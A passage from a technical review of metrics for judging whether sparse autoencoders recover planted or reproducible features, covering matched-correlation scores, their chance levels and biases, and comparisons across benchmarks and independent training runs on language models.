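For the last property, Joshi and colleagues drew the codes at random, independently of the factors. With as many codes as factors, the score was about 0.3 when the ratio of codes to samples was 0.1, 0.83 when it was 0.5, and 0.95 when it was 1. They advise against trusting the score when this ratio exceeds 0.1, and recommend always reporting the score of a random encoder of the same size.

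The cause is the same as for random directions. Subtracting the mean from a signal measured on $N$ samples leaves a vector in $N-1$ dimensions, and the correlation of two signals is the cosine between their vectors. Joshi and colleagues therefore derive a chance level of about $\sqrt{2\ln p/N}$ for $p$ codes.

Their formula gives only 0.48, but they observed 0.83. They attribute the gap to approximations that fail in small samples, but this doesn't seem to explain it. The formula values in their comparison are all for ten codes, so 0.48 is the value for 20 samples. In 19 dimensions, the best of ten random codes has an absolute correlation of about 0.42 with a given factor, and one-to-one matching can only lower the average. A score of 0.83 is about twice what independent noise should produce with 20 samples, so something else in the set-up probably contributed to it.

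The ratio of codes to samples is also a poor guide to the chance level. By Joshi and colleagues' formula, the chance level is 0.48 for ten codes and 20 samples, but 0.03 for 10,000 codes and 20,000 samples. Their example is a language model with 4,096-dimensional activations and a few hundred samples. With 400 samples, the formula gives 0.20, which is worth reporting but far from a perfect score. Their advice to report a random baseline is still sound.

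The direction-based score also has a noise floor, but it depends on the dimension of the space instead of the number of samples. More data lowers the floor for activations but not for directions, because the dimension of a model's activations is fixed.

Sparse codes could have a higher chance level than the formula predicts, because Joshi and colleagues used noise that was active on every sample. If a planted feature is active at only one of 10,000 data points, a latent that fires only at that point correlates with it perfectly. With 16,384 latents that each fire at random about once in the dataset, there is about a 45% chance that at least one does this. A dataset with many samples in total can therefore still be far too small for rare features.

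### Correlated factors

Joshi and colleagues next fixed an encoder that mixes the factors and varied only the correlation $\rho$ between them. The score rose with $\rho$, reaching 0.97 although every code was still a mixture. The simplest of their examples has three factors. One code copies the first factor, which is uncorrelated with the others, and the remaining two codes both equal the sum of the second and third. The score is

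$$\frac13\left(1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}\right),$$

which is 0.80 for uncorrelated factors and 0.98 when $\rho = 0.9$. This happens because strongly correlated factors are nearly the same signal, so a code that tracks their sum also tracks each of them.

The score does not always increase with the correlation $\rho$. In another example, the second code is $z_2 + \varepsilon z_3$ and the third is $\varepsilon z_2 + z_3$, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The score is lowest at $\rho = -\varepsilon$ and approaches 1 as $\rho$ approaches 1 or −1. Subtracting a fixed amount can't correct the error, because it depends on both the correlation and the mixing.

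This failure does not directly affect scores based on decoder directions. The cosine between two directions doesn't depend on the data, so changing how often a fixed dictionary's features occur together doesn't change its score. Correlation can still change which dictionary an autoencoder learns. For instance, the autoencoder may merge two features that always occur together, which lowers the direction-based score.

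However, overlap between the true directions has the same effect on cosines that correlation between factors has on activations. If two features have cosine $\mu$, a latent halfway between them has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+\mu)/2}$ with each, which is the square root in the formula above with $\mu$ in place of $\rho$. At $\mu = 0.9$, two copies of this merged latent would have a matched score of 0.97 without separating the features. Random planted directions in 768 dimensions hardly overlap, so the problem should be rare in benchmarks built from them. It may be more common in language models, if related concepts have similar directions.

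### Missing factors

Joshi and colleagues copied some of ten independent factors exactly and dropped the rest. The matched score was 1.0 even when only one factor remained, because the score is averaged over the smaller set and so leaves out the dropped factors. The same is true when matching directions.

Dividing by the number of true factors would penalise every omission, even those that lose no information. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit described by temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four quantities vary freely. An encoder that captures only temperature and current has all the information, but it would score 0.5 out of 1 with the fixed denominator.

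They compared the matched score with $R^2$, which measures how well a regression on all the codes predicts each factor. When every factor was independent, $R^2$ was about equal to the fraction of factors kept. When one factor was the cube of another, dropping the cube left $R^2$ near 1, which is correct because no information was lost. But when a factor depended jointly on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, dropping it lowered $R^2$ even though no information was lost, because the regression failed to find the relationship. None of the scores they tested detected this kind of redundancy.

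For planted features, the fixed denominator is usually still the better choice, since the experimenter knows which features can vary independently. The exception is a set of features that always occur together in fixed proportions, because the data then contain only their combined direction and no method could recover them separately.

### Factors spread over several codes

The score can also be too low. Joshi and colleagues represented each factor by several codes that determine it only jointly. For two codes per factor, they used the sine and cosine of the factor's value. For more, they divided the factor's range into intervals and gave each interval a code that is active only there. Every factor could be recovered exactly from its codes, but the score fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to about 0.65 with ten. Adding rescaled copies of existing codes did not change the score.

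Whether this carries over to directions depends on how the feature is split. If the latents share one decoder direction and fire on different inputs, as in Suvorikova and colleagues' model of splitting, it does not, because the direction-based score is still 1. If the latents instead always fire together and only their sum points along the feature's direction, the direction-based score is low, even though every latent's activation correlates perfectly with the feature. A large gap between the direction-based and activation-based scores can therefore help show which kind of splitting has occurred.

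### Blindness to the encoder

The direction-based score can also be misleading, because it uses only the decoder. Suppose an autoencoder has learned two perpendicular features perfectly, and we swap its two decoder columns without changing the encoder. The latent that detects the first feature now adds the second feature's direction to the reconstruction, so the data point $(2,0)$ is reconstructed as $(0,2)$. The squared error is 8, twice what the autoencoder would get by always returning zero. The matched score is still 1, because it is designed to ignore the order of the columns.

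Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used this kind of shuffle as a control. In one test, Chanin compared an autoencoder with 16,384 latents, trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, with two damaged versions. One had a shuffled decoder, and the other had random weights and a threshold that kept the usual number of latents active.

| Benchmark | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
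|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Sparse probing predicts a concept from a few latents, and automated interpretation tests whether a written description predicts when a latent fires. Neither uses the decoder, so neither detects the shuffle. The other two benchmarks measure what happens after editing latents, which does involve the decoder, and their scores collapse. This means that pairing a direction-based score with an encoder-only benchmark is not enough to rule out a shuffle. Each would find its own half of the autoencoder intact. (The last column is also a reminder that probing has a high chance level.)

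Training for reconstruction produces encoders that fire too often. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on the synthetic benchmark with 16,384 planted features, using five designs and between 15 and 45 active latents per input. As the number of active latents rose, GT-MCC rose slowly or levelled off, and it stayed above 0.55. The F1 score, which measures how accurately latents fire when their features are present, fell steadily for four of the five designs. Someone choosing the sparsity level by GT-MCC alone would therefore tend to choose too many active latents.

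Matching the encoder and decoder separately can test whether they belong together. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* computes one Hungarian matching from encoder directions and another from decoder directions, then reports how often both pair a feature with the same latent in the reference run. It counts a feature as shared only if both cosines exceed a threshold. If we compared an autoencoder with a copy whose encoder and decoder directions had been randomly re-paired, the two matchings would agree on one latent on average, whatever the dictionary size. With planted features, we can pair latents with features by direction, then check how well the activations in each pair correlate.

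For trained autoencoders, the choice of matching may not matter much. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched dictionaries trained on the image model CLIP from three seeds, first by decoder cosine and then by each latent's average activation on 50,000 images. Three measures of consistency ranked the competing methods identically under both matchings. But two matchings can produce the same ranking even if they pair many latents differently, so this result supports comparisons between methods more than claims about particular latents.

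The decoder can also limit an autoencoder's score more than the encoder does. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) kept the decoders from trained autoencoders and replaced the encoders with FISTA, an iterative algorithm that solves for a sparse code separately for each input. This barely improved the activation-based score. With the true dictionary, the same algorithm scored at least 0.95 for 50 to 10,000 factors, so the learned directions were the main obstacle. O'Neill and colleagues found that a better encoder helps, but in their experiments the decoder was fixed at the true dictionary. The two results are compatible because a better encoder can improve the codes substantially only once the directions are approximately right.

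## Matched scores of sparse autoencoders on planted features

O'Neill and colleagues brought the matched score to sparse autoencoders, and later planted-feature benchmarks adopted it. Their main experiment used 16 planted directions in 8 dimensions. Each data point combined exactly three of them, with weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. They compared an ordinary autoencoder with three alternatives:

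- an autoencoder whose encoder has a hidden layer;
- sparse coding, which optimises a separate code for every data point while it learns the dictionary;
- the ordinary autoencoder with its codes re-optimised after training.

Each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes from 1,024 data points. On directions, the ordinary autoencoder scored about 10% lower than both sparse coding and the autoencoder with a hidden layer. On activations, sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than the other three methods, which had similar scores. A better encoder seems to help more during training, when it can change which directions the decoder learns, than when it replaces the original encoder after training, as in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests.

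A much older method, which alternates between updating the dictionary and solving a penalised regression for the codes, scored clearly higher than all the gradient-trained methods on both directions and activations. One possible reason is that standard regression software can return negative codes, whereas a ReLU autoencoder cannot output negative activations, and the planted weights were negative half the time. This restriction also limits the autoencoder's activation-based score. A latent that returned its feature's positive weights exactly, and zero otherwise, would correlate with the signed weights at only 0.73.

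O'Neill and colleagues report scores of 0.7 to 0.8 in this unsupervised setting, but the scores fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 when they made some features much more common than others. If the scores compare directions, 0.5 to 0.6 is no better than chance, because 16 random directions in 8 dimensions would score slightly above 0.6 by Pearson correlation. If they compare activations, even 0.5 is much better than chance, because 16 random codes would score under 0.1 on 1,024 test points.

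They also ran a larger experiment with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, but they trained its encoders on the true codes, so it measures how well an encoder can predict codes, not whether an autoencoder finds the directions.

### TopK against the standard autoencoder

Song and colleagues used the same three sizes, with 50,000 data points and five random seeds. Their TopK autoencoder reached a GT-MCC of 0.97. The standard autoencoder, with a ReLU and an activation penalty, peaked at 0.72 during training and then fell to 0.63.

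On a scale where chance (a raw score of about 0.6 here) is 0 and perfect recovery is 1, TopK scores about 0.9. The standard autoencoder finishes training below 0.1, so by then it has lost most of what it had learned about the planted directions.

Two aspects of the experiment favour TopK. Song and colleagues set its number of active latents to the true value of three, which nobody would know for a language model. The planted weights also take both signs, so a ReLU autoencoder would need 32 latents for these 16 features but has only 16. If their TopK encoder keeps signs, as their theory assumes, it does not have this problem. Part of the difference between 0.97 and 0.63 may therefore come from how each autoencoder handles negative weights rather than how it enforces sparsity.

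The same experiment is the paper's main evidence that PW-MCC, the agreement between two training runs, can stand in for GT-MCC when the true features are unknown. The two scores rose and fell together during training and ended at similar values for both the TopK and the standard autoencoder. This match is informative for TopK, since two runs that both score 0.97 against the true features must agree with each other. It is much weaker evidence for the standard autoencoder, because two unrelated random dictionaries would also have a PW-MCC of about 0.6.

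### Does TopK training satisfy the uniqueness theorem?

Song and colleagues explain TopK's success with Hillar and Sommer's theorem, which says that under the spark condition only one dictionary can reproduce a suitable set of sparse data. In 2025, Song and colleagues wrote that TopK training "directly optimizes for the mathematical prerequisites" of the theorem. The 2026 version is more cautious. It lists three conditions that would together be sufficient:

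1. every code has exactly $k$ active latents;
2. the reconstruction error is close to zero on data that include the codes the theorem requires;
3. encoding a point built from a $k$-sparse code $f$ approximately returns $f$, a property they call the round trip.

It also concedes that nobody can check from the data alone whether they include the required codes.

The first condition holds by design. The third cannot hold exactly for an overcomplete dictionary if two or more features are active together. O'Neill and colleagues proved a similar result for ReLU encoders by comparing the ranks of two matrices, and the same idea works for TopK.

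Let $A$ be the true dictionary, with $n$ atoms in $m$ dimensions and $n > m$. The encoder multiplies each data point by $W_{\text{enc}}$, so a true code $f$ produces the pre-activations $Gf$, where $G = W_{\text{enc}}A$. Now suppose that TopK returns $f$ for every code with $k$ active features. Take any set $S$ of $k$ features. For codes that are active on $S$, TopK must keep exactly those latents, and their pre-activations must equal the weights in $f$. This means

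$$G_{SS}\, f_S = f_S \quad \text{for every } f_S ,$$

so the block $G_{SS}$ is the identity. If $k \ge 2$, every pair of features belongs to some such set, so every off-diagonal entry of $G$ is zero and $G$ itself is the identity. The identity has rank $n$, but $G$ passes through an $m$-dimensional space and has rank at most $m$. This is a contradiction. An encoder bias does not help, because the same equations force it to be zero.

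The second condition fails for the same reason. If the decoder has learned the true dictionary and the spark condition holds, only the code $f$ reproduces $Af$ exactly. Zero reconstruction error would therefore require the encoder to recover $f$ exactly from $Af$. So in the overcomplete case, the theorem never strictly applies to a TopK autoencoder with the usual linear encoder.

Their condition asks only for an approximate round trip, so the size of the unavoidable error matters. A matrix of rank at most $m$ satisfies

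$$\lVert G \rVert_F^2 \;\ge\; \frac{(\operatorname{tr} G)^2}{m} .$$

With 16 features, 8 dimensions and ones on the diagonal, the squared entries of $G$ must add up to at least 32. The diagonal accounts for 16, which leaves at least 16 for the 240 off-diagonal entries, so their root mean square is at least 0.26. Each active latent also picks up the weights of the two other active features through these entries. Even if TopK always selected the right latents, their activations would have an error of about 0.37, compared with a standard deviation of 1 for the true weights. Shrinking the diagonal reduces this error only slightly, to 0.34.

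TopK scored 0.97, so encoder errors of that size evidently do not prevent it from learning the directions. The planted dictionary is identifiable in principle, because 16 random directions in 8 dimensions satisfy the spark condition for three active features. But the theorem does not explain why gradient descent finds it. O'Neill and colleagues discuss weaker theorems that may be closer to an explanation. These assume that training starts near the true dictionary and that the codes are random, and they guarantee only that the encoder usually identifies the right active features.

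### Too many or too few latents

Song and colleagues' TopK autoencoder scored 0.95 against the ground truth with 160 latents for 80 planted features, and 0.75 with 80 latents for 800 features. They warn against comparing the two scores directly, because the number of features changes along with the number of latents.

The 0.95 is also an average over all 80 features, while the 0.75 leaves out the 720 features that have no partner. Counting each of those as zero would lower the 0.75 to 0.075.

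Song and colleagues then tested which features receive the scarce latents. They divided the 800 features into ten groups of 80 and drew each data point's eight active features from a single group. The most common group appeared ten times as often as the rarest. After training, they matched latents to features and counted the latents assigned to each group. The number $D_i$ for group $i$ approximately followed

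$$D_i \approx 80\; \frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta \approx 1.34 ,$$

where $p_i$ is the group's probability. With $\beta = 1$, the latents would be divided in proportion to frequency and the most common group would get 27 of the 80. The fitted law gives it 36, and it gives the rarest group fewer than two. GT-MCC was also higher for the common groups.

Matching could make this concentration look weaker than it is. If two latents point at the same common feature, only one can be matched with it. The other must be matched with a different feature, which may belong to a rarer group. A nearest-neighbour count would assign both latents to the common group.

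Song and colleagues expect common groups to have more latents than features and rare groups to have fewer, even within one autoencoder. The ten-group experiment does not show the first case, since 36 latents are fewer than half of the group's 80 features. A larger experiment, with 400,000 features in groups of eight and an autoencoder with 1,000 latents, probably includes it. Even dividing the latents in proportion to group frequency would give the most common group more than 20 latents for its eight features. In this larger experiment, they measured only agreement between runs, and found that matched latents were more similar when they were active more often.

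Korznikov and colleagues, who used maximum similarity instead of matching, likewise found that autoencoders recovered mainly the most frequent features.

### Results on SynthSAEBench

Most of these experiments used independent features of equal status. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to resemble a language model more closely. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The most frequent are active on at most 40% of data points, and the least frequent on about one in 2,000. Of these features, 10,880 are arranged in 128 trees. A child feature can be active only when its more general parent is, and only one child of the same parent can be active at a time. On average, 34 features are active on each data point.

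They recommend training autoencoders with 4,096 latents, arguing that autoencoders for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. They tested five designs, with 15 to 45 active latents per data point and five seeds for each setting. Two of the designs produced opposite results.

A Matryoshka autoencoder trains each nested part of its dictionary, here the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, to reconstruct the input on its own. This encourages the early latents to represent common, general features. The Matryoshka autoencoder had the highest GT-MCC and was best at detecting when features were active, but it reconstructed the input poorly.

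A matching-pursuit autoencoder picks the latent that best fits the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the procedure on what is left. It had the best reconstructions but low GT-MCC and poor detection. Comparing the two designs by reconstruction error alone would therefore have favored the one that recovered the planted features less well.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, the matching-pursuit autoencoder reconstructed the data better, unlike the other designs, but its GT-MCC fell. They conclude that it uses accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error without learning the features. The fall in GT-MCC is stronger evidence for this because the chance level rose: for these sizes, a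 random dictionary would score about 0.10 in 1,536 dimensions and 0.25 in 256.

This seems to conflict with O'Neill and colleagues, who found that more powerful encoders improved the learned directions, but their dictionaries had as many latents as features. With only a quarter as many latents, no dictionary can represent every feature separately, and a more flexible encoder may make better use of mixed directions. The two studies also used different encoders, so neither establishes how encoder power affects recovery in general.

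Most changes to the synthetic data, including deeper trees and stronger correlations between features, did not change how the designs ranked. The exception was making the strength of each feature vary more from one data point to the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this, GT-MCC rose for every design while detection became worse. They suggest that high variance makes the directions easier to find but makes weak activations hard to distinguish from overlap with other features. At the highest variance, the standard autoencoder with an activation penalty had the best GT-MCC of all five designs, and they do not know why. A ranking by GT-MCC can therefore depend on a property of the data that nobody knows how to set realistically.

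Matryoshka autoencoders also did worse at low activity levels, apparently because many of their latents almost never fired. GT-MCC includes these latents because it uses only the decoder. A latent that never receives a training signal keeps a roughly random direction, and its best match will usually have a cosine of about 0.15. If 10% of latents were like this and the rest averaged 0.75, the score would be 0.69. Reporting the number of dead latents alongside the score would help show whether a low score comes from dead latents or from poor matches among the others.

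### How the matched score compares with other benchmarks

The 35 autoencoders that Chanin later trained on the same data had GT-MCC values from 0.56 to 0.79. These values are far above the chance level of 0.15 but correspond to typical errors from about 56 down to 38 degrees. For comparison, a latent that mixes two perpendicular features equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each, and one that mixes three equally has 0.58.

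An autoencoder of this width can score perfectly. Chanin included a control whose decoder was the first 4,096 planted directions and whose encoder returned their exact activations, so its GT-MCC was 1. But that solution leaves out the other 12,288 features, and minimising reconstruction error tends to mix some of them into the available latents. The shortfall may therefore come partly from the training objective, and not only from a failure to optimise it.

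The same autoencoders did very well on sparse probing, which predicts whether a feature is active from a few latents. With 16 latents, accuracy on the 4,096 most frequent features was above 0.99 for almost every autoencoder. A probe can combine several impure latents and use its own threshold for each, so it can work even when no latent points exactly along the feature.

Probing could still help rank autoencoders despite its high accuracy. Chanin measured the rank correlation between each benchmark and GT-MCC, where 1 means both rank the autoencoders identically. For probing single features, the correlation was 0.76 with four latents and 0.49 with 16. With 16 latents, it rose to 0.87 when the target was a logical combination of two or three features, a harder task that leaves more room for accuracy to differ between autoencoders.

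Other benchmarks did worse. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting latents can remove an unwanted association from a classifier. Its correlation with GT-MCC was 0.65 when ten latents were deleted but −0.64 when 500 were. With ten deleted, it ranked the perfect control below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. Targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether deleting latents damages one classifier while sparing related ones, had a correlation of −0.03 with GT-MCC at its usual setting.

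A low correlation with GT-MCC does not by itself show that a benchmark is poor, because GT-MCC ignores the encoder. This is why GT-MCC did not fall with detection as the number of active latents rose, although Chanin suggests that it withstands excess firing only while the encoder can still detect when a feature is present. The perfect control is stronger evidence against a benchmark, because its encoder and decoder are both correct.

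Song and colleagues, by contrast, report that GT-MCC fell when the activity level $k$ was too small or too large. They used smaller synthetic data, so their finding may not apply to an autoencoder much narrower than the true dictionary. But it does mean that GT-MCC does not always stay flat as $k$ changes.

### Counting recovered features

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* reports a count instead of an average. Its planted features were 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, with up to about eight active at once and weights between 1 and 2. In some versions, certain features could be active only together with a partner. The autoencoders had a ReLU, an activation penalty and no decoder bias.

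A feature counted as matched if it could be assigned its own latent with a signed cosine of at least 0.95. The assignment used maximum bipartite matching, which maximizes the number of pairs that meet this threshold. Unlike the Hungarian algorithm, it does not distinguish between a cosine of 0.96 and one of 0.99, or between 0.94 and 0. Over 200 training runs, it found 215 matches out of a possible 51,200, or 0.42%. About 85% of the matches came from the 20 runs with 512 latents.

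The table shows the runs in which half of the possible feature pairs were nested. The last two columns give the average number of features, out of 256, whose best latent reached each threshold.

| Penalty | Latents | Median best cosine | At least 0.90 | At least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 256 | 0.472 | 2.2 | 0.1 or fewer |
| 0.0003 | 256 | 0.512 | 9.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.001 | 256 | 0.572 | 15.4 | 0.3 |
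| 0.003 | 256 | 0.727 | 23.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 256 | 0.584 | 0.0 | 0.1 or fewer |
| 0.001 | 512 | 0.712 | 34.3 | 9 |

The count depends heavily on the threshold. At a penalty of 0.003, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 raises the count from about one feature to 23. The count and the median can also rank runs differently. With 256 latents, a penalty of 0.01 gives a slightly higher median cosine than a penalty of 0.001, but no features reach 0.90, compared with 15 at the lower penalty.

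The headline figure of 0.42% therefore looks worse than the GT-MCC values of 0.56 to 0.79 on SynthSAEBench, but the directions may be of similar quality, since the median cosines here range from 0.47 to 0.73. The nearest of 256 random latents would have a cosine of about 0.34, so the autoencoders had learned something about the planted directions, but very few latents were close to a single feature.

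Doubling the number of updates at a penalty of 0.003 barely raised the median cosine, from 0.727 to 0.729. A small-batch training procedure that needed less compute reached about the same value. None of the 3,300 further runs with that procedure, which covered many combinations of settings, achieved full recovery either.

One possible reason is that between 75 and 123 latents were active on a typical data point, counting even very small activations, although the data have only 64 dimensions. With that many active atoms, different sets of weights can reconstruct the same point, so uniqueness theorems for sparse codes do not apply to the dictionary. A design that enforces sparsity directly might do better on these data, but the study did not test one.

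The study also found no merged latents, but its narrow definition of merging makes this result less informative. A latent counted as merged only if it lay within a distance of 0.05 of a combination of two features, which means that more than 99.7% of its squared length had to lie in their plane. A latent that mixed three features, or two features and some noise, would not count.

### Would maximum similarity have given the same results?

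For the phase-diagram count, a nearest-neighbour count and a one-to-one count should be identical. Two features can share a latent at a cosine of 0.95 only if their own cosine is at least 0.805, and random directions in 64 dimensions are almost never that close. The study reports both measures for two of its checks, and they agree. After the longer training, about one feature per run had a latent above 0.95, and the matched fraction was about 0.004, or one feature in 256. With small batches, the figures were 0.25 features per run and a matched fraction of 0.001.

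None of the planted-feature experiments described here appears to report both an average matched score and an average maximum-similarity score. The published values still imply lower limits, because matching can only reduce the average over the smaller dictionary.

| Experiment | Features | Latents | Matched score | Implied maximum-similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, TopK | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | At least 0.97 in both directions |
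| Song and colleagues, standard | 16 | 16 | 0.63 | At least 0.63 in both directions |
| Song and colleagues, surplus latents | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | At least 0.95, true to learned |
| Song and colleagues, too few latents | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | At least 0.75, learned to true |
| Chanin | 16,384 | 4,096 | 0.56–0.79 | At least the same, learned to true |

The gap can be at most 0.03 for the successful TopK run and 0.05 for the run with surplus latents. It could be much larger for the standard autoencoder, since even a random dictionary of that size scores about 0.08 higher under nearest neighbours than under matching. But the true-to-learned score would almost certainly still rank TopK first. For the standard autoencoder to average 0.97 with a matched score of only 0.63, many features would have to share very accurate latents, which requires pairs of features with a cosine of about 0.88. Sixteen random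 directions in 8 dimensions usually contain no such pair.

SynthSAEBench is harder to judge because its feature trees could make several latents closest to the same general feature. Suppose one latent equals a general feature and four others each combine it with a different specific feature, with a cosine of 0.75 to the general feature and 0.66 to the specific one. The learned-to-true score pairs all five latents with the general feature and gives 0.80. Matching pairs each mixed latent with its own specific feature and gives 0.73. The drop is small because each mixed latent is also close to a specific feature. Duplicate latents would lower the matched score much more, since a second copy of a feature would have to be matched to an unrelated feature at a cosine of about 0.15.

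Feature uniqueness, which the benchmark also computes, cannot distinguish these cases. It would be only 0.2 for the five latents above, which is consistent with a gap as large as 0.8, although the actual gap is 0.07. The designs may also differ in how often they mix general and specific features, so a maximum-similarity score could narrow or widen the Matryoshka autoencoder's lead. Both scores come from the same similarity matrix, so anyone with the trained decoders could measure the gap without further training.

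## One-to-one matching between independently trained autoencoders

Researchers cannot compute GT-MCC for an autoencoder trained on a language model, but they can train a second autoencoder from different random starting weights and match the two dictionaries. If training finds features that the model uses, both runs should find them. The two best-known measurements of this agreement, about 30% and about 0.80, seem to support opposite conclusions.

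### Counting shared latents

The lower figure comes from Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Most of their experiments used TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on the output of a feedforward block in Pythia-160M. The runs started from different weights but processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Paulo and Belrose applied the Hungarian algorithm twice to each pair of runs, once to the cosines between decoder directions and once to those between encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cosines were at least 0.7.

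The cosines of the matched pairs clustered around two values, one high and one low. Pairs on which the two matchings agreed had an average cosine of 0.72, and the others averaged 0.33. Random dictionaries of this size would average about 0.15, so even the poor matches were better than chance. An earlier blog post by EleutherAI, the research group where both authors work, explains that the threshold was set at 0.7 because this excludes over 99% of the latents on which the two matchings disagree.

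By this rule, the two runs shared 42% of their latents. The blog post reported 53% for the same model, layer, width and amount of training, so the figure could easily be off by ten points. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

Training more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only a little. With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in any one run had no counterpart in the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some latents would never have a counterpart, however many runs were trained, though nine runs are few for such an extrapolation.

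The overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents or the number active at once, and it rose with longer training. Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted where the latent was active with an accuracy of 0.865. The latent matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to short strings inside longer words.

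### An average of 0.80

Song and colleagues report the higher figure, a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK. They trained seven designs of autoencoder, each with 16,384 latents, on activations from 500 million tokens. The activations came from Pythia-160M's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. For each design, they tried several settings and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to a typical result. Nelson and colleagues obtained a similar 0.813 for TopK on the same model.

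Song and colleagues also grouped the matched pairs from two TopK runs by how often the latents were active.

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Mean cosine | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 0.280 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 0.295 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 0.209 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 0.157 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 | 0.087 |

The cosine rises from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent, but those two groups together contain only 1% of the latents. For the other 99%, the group means range from 0.74 to 0.89, and the spread within each group is larger than that range. Frequency is therefore a fairly weak predictor of whether a particular latent will reappear. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the rarest latents usually had no counterpart, but many of their unshared latents were active more often than latents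 that appeared in all nine runs.

Latents paired with a higher cosine seem to have more similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model explain each latent and then rate the similarity of each pair's explanations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.7 for pairs with cosines below 0.11, 4.1 for cosines between 0.34 and 0.58, and 8.3 for cosines above 0.58. Each average comes from only 20 pairs. The top range covers 83% of all pairs, so these ratings cannot show whether latents with a cosine of 0.6 are as similar in meaning as latents with a cosine of 0.95.

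### How 30% and 0.80 can both be right

The 30% is the proportion above a threshold, and the 0.80 is a mean. If half the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the mean would be 0.80, but only 50% of the pairs would exceed a threshold of 0.7.

Song and colleagues' results give a rough range for the share of pairs that pass Paulo and Belrose's threshold for decoder directions, a cosine of 0.7. At most 83% can pass, because only 83% have a cosine above 0.58. The lower limit comes from the mean cosine over the whole frequency table, which is 0.83. Even if every pair below 0.58 were at the top of its range, the remaining pairs would need a mean of 0.90 to produce that average, which is possible only if at least two-thirds of them are above 0.7. So if both sets of results describe the same two runs, between 56% and 83% of the pairs pass.

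Paulo and Belrose's Pythia result can also be converted to a mean. At least 42% of their pairs belong to the group that averages 0.72, and the rest average at least 0.33, so the overall mean is between 0.49 and 0.72. The two studies still differ on either scale, but by much less than the gap between 30% and 0.80.

| Study | Model | Latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Same partner in both matchings, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
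| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Same | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Nearest decoder direction at 0.7 or more | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Mean absolute cosine after matching | 0.80 |

Width probably explains much of the remaining difference. The results in the table improve as the dictionaries get narrower, and Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend when they changed only the width. Paulo and Belrose's matching rule is also stricter because it includes the encoder. Song and colleagues chose their settings by PW-MCC, which favours their results, and the activations came from different parts of the models.

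Every result in the table is for TopK autoencoders, so the type of autoencoder does not explain the gap. In the 2025 version of their paper, Song and colleagues attribute the 30% overlap to standard autoencoders, but Paulo and Belrose's Llama autoencoders used TopK.

The studies disagree about which design is most reproducible. TopK and its close variant BatchTopK had the highest PW-MCC in Song and colleagues' comparison, but Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between autoencoders with a ReLU and an activation penalty than between TopK autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and also tested other designs, found the same. They called a latent stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs. With about 60 latents active at once, 81% of latents were stable in the ReLU design and 52% in TopK.

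One possible reason for the disagreement is that Song and colleagues' standard autoencoder had many latents that were almost never active, and their roughly random directions lowered the average. If so, the ranking may depend on how well each team prevented latents from going unused.

### Does the matching rule matter?

The choice between one-to-one matching and nearest neighbours does not seem to explain any of these disagreements. The two rules gave almost the same results in Paulo and Belrose's study and in Gerasimov and colleagues' (an overlap of 0.978), as expected if most of the matched latents met the separation condition.

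There are strong practical reasons to use nearest neighbours instead of one-to-one matching in large comparisons. EleutherAI needed eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory to match two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents one-to-one with SciPy.

The difference is somewhat larger when the runs agree less. Suvorikova and colleagues report both scores for their small autoencoders on TinyStories-1M. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) compares the two rules less directly.

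| Quantity compared between runs | One-to-one | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine, Suvorikova and colleagues | 0.408 | 0.435 |
| Activation similarity, Suvorikova and colleagues | 0.570 | 0.625 |
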